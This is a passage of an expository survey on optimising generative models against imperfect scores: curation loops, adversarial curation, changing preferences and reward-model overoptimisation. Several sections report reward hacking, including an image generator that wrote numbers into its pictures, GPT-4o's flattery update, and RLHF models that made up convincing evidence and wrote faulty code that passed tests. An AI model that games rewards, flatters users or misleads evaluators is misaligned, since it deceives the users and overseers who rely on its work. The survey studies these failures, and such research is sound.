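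This is compatible with the finding by Huang and colleagues that a model can improve at mathematics by training on its most probable answers. A mathematics problem often has one correct result, to which the model can assign a large share of its probability, whereas a story has countless good versions that are each very improbable. Huang and colleagues also chose among only 50 samples instead of searching all possible texts. But probability has limits as a score even for questions with definite answers. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) used different probability thresholds to separate a small Qwen model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Raising the threshold made the classification more accurate at first, then made little difference, and finally made it less accurate. The paper recommends using probability to filter out bad answers rather than maximising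 it.

### Newer evidence from human writing

Human writers often choose words to which a language model assigns low probability. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how five language models ranked each token in human-written fiction, news and encyclopedia articles. The typical token ranked first or second, but the average rank was between 50 and 155 because some tokens ranked very low. Sampling only from a model's ten most likely tokens excludes about 18% of the tokens that people used. Nucleus sampling, which draws from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities total at least 90%, excludes about 8%. In a separate test with GPT-2 models, the ten-token limit excluded 42% of the tokens in content words, such as nouns and verbs, and 12% of those in function words. A student model trained only on text sampled this way would get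 no examples of the excluded choices in their original contexts.

Garcés Arias and colleagues also compared human quality ratings of 300 texts with what they call machine probability, a classifier's estimate of the chance that a machine wrote the text. The classifier uses the text's predictability and the variety of its word sequences, and its estimate is different from the likelihood of the text itself. The correlation with quality was only 0.097 and not statistically significant, so text that looks statistically human is not necessarily good. Text from beam search, which looks for likely text, had the lowest average rating, 2.00 out of 5. Text from contrastive search, which penalises repetition, averaged 2.30, and human text averaged 3.26.

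In creative writing, slightly less predictable text may be better. *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers* (2026) compared the predictability of stories with quality scores from a model trained on expert preferences. Less predictable text tended to score higher, but the average correlations were only 0.07 for human writing and 0.11 for model writing. On one collection of stories, scores peaked at a moderate level of predictability for most models, much as the crowdworkers' ratings did. Because the effect is small and the scoring model only approximates expert preferences, this is weak evidence for making text less predictable, but stronger evidence against treating likelihood as a measure of literary quality.

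### Images evolved to maximise a classifier's confidence

In an early demonstration of optimizing images against a score, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce images that a classifier would label with high confidence. The algorithm hill-climbed on the classifier's confidence by making random changes to images and keeping a new image if the classifier gave it a higher confidence for some category than the best image found so far for that category.

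The classifier had learned 1,000 categories from ImageNet. After 5,000 generations, its median confidence in the best image for each category was about 88%, but most of the images were abstract patterns that no person would have recognised as the object. Some contained a feature of the object, such as yellow and black stripes for a school bus. Another version of the algorithm changed pixels independently and produced images that looked like static, which the classifier assigned to some categories with more than 99% confidence.

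The score in this experiment was p(category | image), not p(image). A classifier has to divide its probability among the categories it was trained on, even when an image belongs to none of them. It can therefore assign nearly all of its probability to "school bus" merely because a pattern looks less like the other categories. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their classifiers with the fooling images labelled as an extra category. When they repeated the search on the retrained ImageNet classifier, median confidence fell to about 12%, but a classifier of handwritten digits remained easy to fool after many rounds of retraining.

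They also suggested that a generative model might recognise fooling images by their low probability. Later work made this less promising. Lu and colleagues confirm an earlier finding that Glow, an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, assigns higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 test images. Adding a little noise to the house numbers reverses the order. So an unfamiliar image can have a high likelihood if it is simple enough.

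Changing the classifier has worked better. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier to give the same answer even when someone deliberately makes small changes to an image. Searching for images that raised this classifier's score produced recognisable objects, so searching against a classifier does not always produce meaningless patterns, as it did in the 2015 result. But Theis wrote in 2024 that there was still no reliable measure of realism that could withstand optimisation across a broad range of tasks. Such a measure would have to give a low score to every kind of unrealistic image that a search might find, and its weaknesses often show only once the search begins. Reward models for images have the same problem.

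## Repeated selection by people, and preferences that change

People can choose the pictures they like without any formula for quality. Midjourney, an image generator, makes four pictures for each request, and the user can pick one to enlarge. JourneyDB, a dataset for training image models, contains only the enlarged pictures. Researchers use the term "curation" for keeping the preferred output out of several candidates and training the next model on it. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this cycle repeats.

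### How picking favourites changes the next model

Let r(x) be the reward of picture x, a number for how much users like it. Ferbach and colleagues assume that a user who sees K pictures picks x_k with probability

exp(r(x_k)) / [exp(r(x_1)) + … + exp(r(x_K))].

If two pictures differ in reward by 1, the user picks the better one 73% of the time. The next model trains on the picks by maximum likelihood. If it reproduces them exactly, the probability of each picture becomes

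p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · E[ K · exp(r(x)) / (exp(r(x)) + S) ],

where S is the sum of exp(r) over the K − 1 rival pictures, and E averages over rivals drawn from the current model. The factor K appears because x could be any one of the K candidates. When K is large, the denominator is close to K times the model's average of exp(r), so K cancels:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · exp(r(x)) / E[exp(r)].

Each round therefore multiplies every picture's probability by exp(reward), then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

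Suppose 10% of a model's pictures have a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. After one round of selection with many candidates, the pictures with a reward of 1 make up 0.1e / (0.1e + 0.9), or 23%, of those selected. With four candidates, their share grows more slowly, partly because two thirds of the sets of four in the first round contain none of them.

| Rounds | Share of liked pictures, many candidates | Share of liked pictures, four candidates |
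|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 23% | 18% |
| 3 | 69% | 46% |
| 5 | 94% | 80% |

Over t rounds with many candidates the factors multiply, so p_t(x) is proportional to p_0(x) · exp(t · r(x)). A standard form of preference training gives the same result. In it, developers look for the distribution p that maximises

E_p[r] − c · KL(p‖p_0),

where the second term penalises p for moving away from the original model. This expression equals −c · KL(p‖p*) plus a constant, where p*(x) is proportional to p_0(x) · exp(r(x)/c). The best choice is therefore p* itself, and setting c = 1/t gives the loop's distribution after t rounds. Developers who train a model on preferences choose the penalty deliberately. In the loop it falls from 1 to 1/2 to 1/3 and so on, although nobody has built a reward model or decided to weaken the penalty.

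### The best outputs the first model could make

Ferbach and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the expected reward rises to its maximum and its variance vanishes. (Strictly, the theorem concerns exp(r) instead of r.) Each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var[exp(r)] / exp(r_max),

where r_max is the highest reward the first model can reach. Selection therefore makes progress only while some outputs are better than others. The variance need not fall from the start. In the example with many candidates, the variance of the reward rises from 0.09 to 0.21 in three rounds, as liked and disliked pictures become more evenly matched, and drops to 0.05 after five.

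The loop converges to the best outputs that the first model could already produce, since selection alone cannot create new ones. The pictures with the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other. For example, if sunsets and harbours both earn the highest reward and the first model drew sunsets twice as often as harbours, the last model will too. With finite samples, the random drift described earlier would reduce this variety as well.

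This limit depends on the assumption that each model can represent any distribution and fits the picks exactly. Trained networks do neither, so they can avoid the limit by generalising from the picks to outputs they have never produced, though these outputs are not always better.

A bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, where each number's reward is the number itself, shows how this can happen. The highest of 1,000 samples is usually a little above 3, and a loop that could only reweight those samples would stop there. If each round instead fits a new bell curve to the picks from many candidates, the mean rises by about 1 per round and passes that level in the fourth round. The fitted curve extends beyond the data, and the higher numbers there are better. In experiments by Abdulsalam and colleagues, a small transformer that learned to merge several rewriting steps into one also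 went beyond the examples in its earlier training, but it had an exact checker to identify which new steps led to the right answer.

### A classifier in place of the users

Ferbach and colleagues tested their theory on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and trucks. In each round, the generator made 50,000 pictures, and simulated users kept 2,500 based on a reward from an image classifier. When the reward was the classifier's probability that a picture showed an airplane, the generator's output collapsed towards airplanes within ten rounds.

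In another experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. The classifier is more confident about some classes than others, so the reward favoured those classes without naming them. Repeated selection turned this small bias into a large one in the model, and the class shares became more uneven with every round. FID deteriorated sharply, mostly because of the uneven classes, but precision rose, so the individual pictures did not necessarily get worse.

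Unlike real users, a classifier makes the same judgement every time. But the people who choose can also share a bias. Ferbach and colleagues point to Simulacra Aesthetic Captions, a set of human ratings used to build a reward model that filtered a large image dataset. According to the documentation for the ratings, the raters were mostly from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Ferbach and colleagues think JourneyDB probably has a similar bias.

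### Users who disagree or mean harm

*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random differences in users' tastes to the model. With many candidates, the outputs with the highest average exp(r) win, where r is the reward a user gives an output. These may not be the outputs with the highest average reward. Suppose every user gives one picture a reward of 1, while another gets 2 from half the users and 0 from the other half. Both average 1, but exp(r) averages 2.7 for the first and 4.2 for the second, so the divisive picture eventually takes over.

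Companies filter data as well. *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a loop in which a model's owner decides which outputs the model should learn from and the public decides which ones to share and keep. Depending on how far the two agree, the loop can collapse to a consensus, settle on outputs that both sides rate highest, or refine one side's choices according to the other's preferences. The paper proves that no such loop can simultaneously preserve diversity, give both sides equal influence and avoid depending on its starting point.

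Some users may want to spoil a model. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, consider a company that recruits people to make misleading choices on a rival's platform. If a share m of the users are malicious and choose according to a reward q, the update for many candidates becomes

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · [ (1 − m) · exp(r(x))/E[exp(r)] + m · exp(q(x))/E[exp(q)] ].

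The expected reward for honest users still increases if exp(r) and exp(q) rise and fall together. If they move in opposite directions, it may still increase, but this is no longer guaranteed. In the earlier example, if 20% of the users have exactly the opposite taste, the share of liked pictures reaches 74% after five rounds instead of 94%, and still approaches 100% in the long run. The long-run share stays below 100% only if more than 1/(1 + e) of users, or about 27%, are malicious.

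Reversing carefully chosen comparisons does more damage than reversing random ones. Wei and Zhang gave simulated users a ranking of the CIFAR-10 classes, with airplanes first and trucks last, and let attacks target 20% of the comparisons. With random reversals, results varied widely between runs, but in one run the model still produced a fair share of the favourite classes. When an algorithm chose which comparisons to reverse, the model ended up producing mostly the least-liked classes. Image quality did not fall noticeably, so inspecting the images for blur or distortion would not have revealed the attack. A similar experiment with 100 classes also ended with more images from the disliked classes. The theory assumes that every update finds the best possible fit, which real training may not do.

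Even honest curation can backfire when models learn from one another. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) studies pairs of models that each train partly on the other's output, such as an image generator and a captioning model. If the generator's users select more of its training data, the captioning model learns from different pictures and later returns different text to the generator. This indirect effect can weaken the benefit of the users' choices or outweigh it, leaving the generator less well matched to their preferences. Experiments confirmed that more human selection does not always improve a model in such a pair. The guarantee that selection raises the expected reward therefore applies to a model that trains only on its own output, and few models on the open web train that way.

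### Reference data as an anchor

Keeping original data protects a loop without selection from collapse, and it also limits how far curation can move a model. Let α be the share of each training set that comes from a fixed reference, either real data or output from the first model. Then

p_{t+1} = α · p_ref + (1 − α) · (distribution of the picks).

If the first model matches the reference, the average of exp(r) stays above its starting level in every later round, as Ferbach and colleagues prove, unless all outputs are equally liked. If α is greater than 1 − 1/K, they also show that the model's KL divergence from the reference never exceeds

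−log[ 1 − (K − 1)(1 − α)/α ].

With four candidates, α must be above 75%. At 80%, the bound is 1.39 nats, or 2 bits, however many rounds follow.

Zhao and colleagues find that the same threshold gives the loop a single stable outcome from any starting point, as long as preferences stay fixed. Without reference data, the outcome can depend on tiny differences in reward. In theory, two equally liked pictures that start with equal shares keep equal shares forever. If one has a reward 0.01 higher, it becomes 148 times as common as the other after 500 rounds when people choose from many candidates each round. With enough reference data, a small change in the rewards changes the outcome only slightly.

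The threshold is sufficient but may not be necessary. Ferbach and colleagues repeated their experiment on classifier confidence with training sets that were two thirds real photographs. The class shares stayed roughly even, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

Training on reference data, such as real photographs, keeps a model close to that data, whatever people prefer. When Wei and Zhang added real photographs to the maliciously curated data, the share of each class in the generator's output moved back towards its share in the photographs, not towards the classes that honest users liked best. Real data can therefore limit the damage from bad selection, but it cannot replace honest selection as a source of information about what people prefer.

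### When users' tastes follow the model

All these results assume that each user's underlying preferences stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, let them change in response to what the model produces. Each output x has a list of features f(x), such as its subject or style, scaled to a length of 1. Users share a taste w, a list of weights on those features with a length of at most 1. The reward is the product w · f(x), which lies between −1 and 1. Each round then updates both the model and the taste:

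p_{t+1}(x) = α · p_ref(x) + (1 − α) · p_t(x) · H(x),

w_{t+1} = (1 − β) · w_t + β · (average of f(x) over the new model's outputs).

H(x) is the factor by which the users' picks raise or lower the probability of x. It has the same form as in the earlier update, except that the reward is now multiplied by τ. A larger τ means users choose more decisively, and β sets how quickly their taste moves towards what they see.

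Suppose a model draws only cats and dogs, and users like both equally, with a weight of 0.5 on each. If the model starts with 55% cats and tastes never change, it will draw 55% cats forever. If tastes can change (with β = 0.1, τ = 5, many candidates and no reference data), users see slightly more cats, come to like them slightly more and pick them more often. The share of cats reaches 70% after five rounds and more than 99% after ten. If the model starts with 45% cats instead, dogs take over in the same way.

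In this example, the average picture's reward rises from 0.5 towards 1, so approval appears to double. By the users' original taste, though, every picture is still worth 0.5, and the only real change is that one kind has disappeared. Under premise C4 of the counterargument, people's preferences change while the score may stay the same. Here the score follows people's preferences perfectly but is still a misleading measure of progress, because the model has helped to change those preferences.

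Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, any output can be a stable end point if no other output has identical features. The model then produces only that output, and users' taste matches it exactly. But they prove lock-in only for an output that already dominates. If its features have nothing in common with those of any other output, it must start with more than 87.5% of the total, and users' taste must start within a distance of 0.25 from its features. The cats in the example met neither condition at the start, so an early advantage can lock in under much weaker conditions than the theorem requires. If two outputs have identical features, users cannot tell them apart by taste, and both can survive in any proportion.

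With enough reference data, the model and the taste always settle at the same outcome, regardless of where they start. The proof requires

(1 − α) · (L_p + 2L_w) < 1,

where L_p = 2e^{2τ}(2 + e^{2τ}) and L_w = 2τe^{4τ}. These quantities limit how strongly a change in the model or the taste can affect the next round. Even for fairly indecisive users, with τ = 1, the condition demands more than 99.7% reference data. At τ = 5, it allows fewer than one curated example in ten billion. The condition is sufficient but far too strict to guide the design of a dataset.

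### Lock-in in experiments

In practice, much less reference data prevented lock-in. Wei and colleagues ran 20 rounds with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, again with a classifier in place of people and τ = 5. With purely synthetic training data, an initial preference for airplanes raised their share of the output from about 10% to more than 95%, and an initial preference for cats led to cats dominating. With 90% real photographs in each training set, both initial preferences led to nearly equal class shares. With 50% real photographs, airplanes settled at around half of the output.

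GPT-2 showed the same pattern with news articles. When the initial preference was for sports, sports articles grew to more than 90% of its output in ten rounds of purely synthetic training. However, the model departed noticeably from the theory, producing news topics unevenly even when it trained only on an even mixture of real ones. A different image generator reached only about 60% airplanes in ten rounds, and its pictures grew blurry as errors accumulated. These networks did not fit the selected outputs exactly, but their departures from the theory led to errors rather than new, better outputs.

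The experiments are weak evidence that changing tastes cause lock-in. The initial taste was entirely for one class, and β was only 0.01, so that class kept at least 82% of its original weight in the users' taste after 20 rounds. The runs therefore nearly repeated the earlier result for fixed preferences. When Wei and colleagues raised β to 0.3, lock-in took longer. The generator was still producing all ten classes, so the users' taste first spread across them and returned to airplanes only later, as these became more common. A taste that adapts quickly can weaken a strong initial preference or, as with the cats and dogs, create a preference where there was none.

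The composition of the reference data also affects the outcome. Wei and colleagues tried to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks each at 8% or more of the output, while simulated users initially preferred airplanes. When an even mixture of the ten classes made up half of each training set, all four ended up below 8%. A reference consisting almost entirely of those four kept each above 8%, although it supplied only a third of the training data. Raising the even mixture to 80% also worked, but at about one and a half times the assumed cost of collecting the data. Whoever chooses the reference therefore decides which parts of the original variety survive. A fixed reference would also make it harder for the model to adapt if people's tastes changed for reasons unrelated to the model.

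### Do models change what people write and think?

The simulated users' tastes change because the equations are written that way. Evidence about real people comes mostly from studies of writing. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 55 of them to a group that could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. About half of this group used it little or not at all to write the text. Heavy use was associated with nearly 70% more essays that took no side. Heavy users also more often felt that their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

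The study randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how much to use it. People with no strong view may have been more willing to let a model write for them, which could explain part of the difference. The study also measured the position taken in the essay, so a neutral essay doesn't show that its writer became neutral.

A second experiment avoids the problem that people choose for themselves whether to use a model. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, along with experts' comments on each. They had three language models revise the same drafts using the same comments, then compared the results with the students' own revisions. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that moved the essays towards a common style and content unlike any of the human essays.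 This happened even when the models were told only to correct grammar. In one example, a student had written that the drawbacks of self-driving cars outweighed the benefits for now, and the edit turned this into a case for waiting until the cars could be introduced efficiently.

Such edits can reach a training loop even if they change no one's mind, because a later model may learn from the edited text as if it were human writing. They can also affect how people judge other work. An analysis cited by Abdulhai and colleagues found that language models had written or heavily edited 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference in 2026. In Abdulhai and colleagues' own comparison, model-written reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on clarity and significance. If selectors rely on models in this way, the models' preferences can enter the loop labelled as human judgement.

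Other studies come closer to showing that people themselves change. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with a biased AI assistant shifted users' later opinions on the topic. They also cite Doshi and Hauser, who found that AI help made individual stories more creative but also more alike. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, people have begun to adopt language models' wording in their own speech. These findings support the direction of change in the taste equation, but none of them measures β, the speed at which repeated exposure changes what people would choose. Real people also see pictures and text from many other sources, which may slow the drift towards any one model, or speed it up if those sources have come to resemble that model.

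## Optimising a learned model of human preference too far

A language model produces far more answers during training than people could compare. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human choices between answers, train a reward model to predict those choices, and use it to score the rest. Training can then run on synthetic answers with synthetic scores, and the original choices are the only human contribution.

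### From comparisons to a score

A rater sees two answers, y and y′, to the same prompt x and picks the better one. The reward model, usually a language model adapted to output a single number r, predicts that the rater will pick y with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x,y) − r(x,y′)])).

This is the earlier formula for picking a favourite picture, applied to two candidates. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss on a comparison is 0.31 nats if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the other, and 1.31 nats if it scores 1 point lower.

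Only differences between scores affect these predictions, so a score of 7 means nothing on its own. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes a more serious problem, which is that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons, and collecting more comparisons does not settle which is right. If the better answer in every pair is also the longer one, the data cannot show whether the raters wanted quality or length. Raters also have biases. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions a tendency to judge an answer by its opening, along with preferences for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user's opinions.

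### How a rare error becomes a common one

A reward model can be right about nearly all of a model's ordinary output and still be a bad target for optimisation. This example adapts one from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026). A model gives a good answer (true quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The reward model's score is 0.6 times the true quality, plus 0.4 if the answer has an impressive but irrelevant feature, which only the bad answer has. The good answer therefore scores 0.54, the mediocre one 0.36 and the bad one 0.64.

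In pairs of different answers drawn from this model, the reward model gives the better answer the higher score 92% of the time. Curating for t rounds with many candidates would multiply each answer's probability by exp(t · score), then rescale the probabilities to sum to 1.

| t | Good answer | Mediocre answer | Bad answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
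| 10 | 78% | 13% | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 75% | 2% | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 50 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

At first, most of the probability moves from the mediocre answer to the good one, and quality improves. Once the mediocre answer has almost disappeared, the bad answer can gain probability only by taking it from the good one. The reward model's error is the same throughout, but it affects 2% of the output at the start and 86% at the end. The average score rises at every step, as premise C3 of the counterargument predicts.

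### Goodhart's law

This problem is usually called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

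| Variant | How the score and the goal come apart | Example with a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that happen to raise it | The highest-scoring of 100 answers is partly good and partly lucky |
| Extremal | Optimisation reaches outputs unlike those for which the score was accurate | Longer answers were better within the usual range, so a simple question gets a 5,000-word reply |
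| Causal | The optimiser changes something that used to accompany quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, so the model pads its answers without adding information |
| Adversarial | Someone with different aims exploits the score | A rival company's recruits deliberately choose bad answers |

Regressional errors are unavoidable with any imperfect score, but they are often harmless. Suppose quality and error are independent and both follow bell curves. The expected quality of an answer then lies above average by

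(score above average) × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

If quality and scoring error have equal variance, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better. Higher-scoring answers still tend to be better, but this changes if large errors are more common than a bell curve allows. *On Goodhart's law* shows that when very large errors are common enough compared with very high quality, average quality falls as the score rises among the highest-scoring answers.

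The 2024 paper finds that among the highest-scoring outputs, quality falls as the score rises. Testing the reward model on ordinary answers would not reveal this, because few of them get extreme scores.

### Experiments with a "gold" reward model

To measure how quality changes under optimisation, researchers would need new human ratings at every stage, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They used it to compare pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the results. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

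They used two methods. Best-of-n selection generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases they measured how far the output had moved from the original model by d, the square root of the KL divergence. The gold reward followed

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n selection, and

d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

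where a and b are constants fitted to the data and the original model's average reward is zero. The proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, levelled off and fell. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mostly to extremal errors. Regressional errors would instead reduce a, the initial rate of improvement.

The square root has a simple explanation. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use a standard inequality to show that a change with a KL divergence of K can raise average quality by at most

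K/t + tσ²/2

for any positive t. The tightest bound comes from t = √(2K)/σ, which gives σ√(2K). Even a perfect judge could therefore improve the output only in proportion to d. Best-of-n selection comes close to this limit. The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the bound is 2.69.

For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. The table shows the best-of-n curve for a = 1 and b = 0.5, values chosen only for illustration.

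| Candidates, n | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | −0.52 |

Choosing among about six candidates gives the best result. With 100 candidates, nearly all the gain is gone, and with 1,000, the chosen answer is on average worse than one picked at random. The reward peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). A better reward model might halve b, which would double the highest reward and move the peak to about 150 candidates.

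With the same constants, the reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = 2.72 with a reward of 1.36 and returns to zero at d = 7.39. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so values of d are not directly comparable between the two methods, and these figures do not show that reinforcement learning is safer.

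Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then accurately predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak reward, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

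The experiment leaves out errors in human judgement, because the gold model is correct by definition. People may choose an answer that only looks right. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball. The proxies may also resemble the gold model more than they would people.

### What newer work has changed

Some newer methods train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. They have the same problem, because the comparisons stand in for what people want and the model can fit them too closely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning curve also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality.

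Gao and colleagues had no clear rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their theory, the true gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is the smaller term, more optimisation can help. If the logarithm is smaller, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they raise it very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%.

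They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold reward it reached when choosing among up to 8,192 answers to new prompts. With the smallest proxy and error-free labels, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for log M and only 57.1% for M. Results were similar, with a slightly worse fit, when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

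The experiments are good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but they barely distinguish the square root of the logarithm from the logarithm. The theory also assumes that the quality of one answer gives no information about the quality of another, whereas real reward models generalise. The judge is again a model, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

Taken at face value, their result means that a purely synthetic loop relying on a fixed set of human comparisons can improve true quality only by a limited amount, however many new answers it generates.

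### Image generators tuned on preference scores

Lambert notes that Midjourney and similar companies use people's choices among generated pictures to fine-tune their image generators. Automated scores can replace those choices. *Generating on Generated* (2025) describes a diffusion model that trains repeatedly on its own images. Training on random samples makes the model worse, so the method keeps images that score well for matching the prompt, aesthetic quality and predicted human preference.

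Such filters can remove obvious defects, but a stronger optimiser may find pictures that score well without satisfying the viewer. In 2023 Kevin Black and colleagues asked an image generator for a certain number of animals and rewarded it when a model that interprets pictures judged that the output matched the request. The generator learned to write something resembling the number into the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. A person would notice this at once, but gradual changes, such as more saturated colours or more uniform faces, would be harder to catch because each picture might still look attractive on its own.

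### Flattery and persuasive mistakes

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in trials with users, though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

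The ratings in this case came from real users, so predicting them better would not have solved the problem. A user may enjoy one flattering answer and still not want an assistant that flatters everyone. Ratings of single answers don't capture that objection.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) looked for a more serious failure, in which training on human feedback (RLHF) makes wrong answers more convincing. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program.

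| Task and reward | Rise in human approval, percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed. When the trained models were wrong, they argued more consistently and made up more believable evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and passed the tests the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

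Major bugs in the training code weaken these results as evidence. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report the bugs in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and argue that they made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they corrected one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims, but they replicated only one setting, so their critique does not rule out the effect. People did approve more of the wrong answers that the original models produced, which shows that a badly flawed reward can teach a model to be persuasive. It is still unclear how often ordinary training on human feedback does this.

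### A preference for the familiar

Human preferences can also narrow a model's output even when the reward model predicts them perfectly. *Verbalized Sampling*, by Zhang and colleagues (2025), finds that raters systematically favour familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the result by saying that raters tend to prefer answers to which the original model assigns a higher probability, even among equally correct answers.

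A short calculation shows how much a mild bias can matter. Suppose all answers are equally good, but the reward includes a bonus for familiarity of α · log p₀(y), where p₀ is the original model. Training that maximises reward minus c times the KL divergence then gives

p(y) proportional to p₀(y) · exp(α · log p₀(y)/c) = p₀(y)^(1 + α/c).

If α equals c, training squares every probability, then rescales them to sum to 1. A story opening that the original model used 20% of the time, alongside 80 others at 1% each, would rise to 83%. This has the same effect as sampling from the original model at a temperature of 0.5, except that the change is built into the model. Collecting more comparisons would measure the bias more accurately but would not remove it.

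Narrowed output is visible in fiction. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 language models write 44,782 stories under several prompting strategies. With ordinary prompts, two randomly chosen characters had the same name 7.3% of the time on average, and names such as Elara and Elias recurred. Giving the models a list of banned names mostly made them repeat other names.

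Preference training is probably only one cause of uniform output. In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) used 15 tasks, such as naming a random digit, to track two families of models through training. Before fine-tuning, the digits the models chose most often depended heavily on the wording of the request. Fine-tuning on example answers made the choices nearly the same for every wording, and preference training then concentrated them further. Mozo Quesada and colleagues, however, cite work in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety and preference training reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models' output is more varied than the text it should match. The familiarity bias contributes to uniformity, but its share of the total effect is uncertain.

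### Limits, averages and fresh labels

Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that penalising KL divergence worked much like stopping training early. The penalty did not raise the gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings. A small KL divergence does not guarantee safety, because a targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal.

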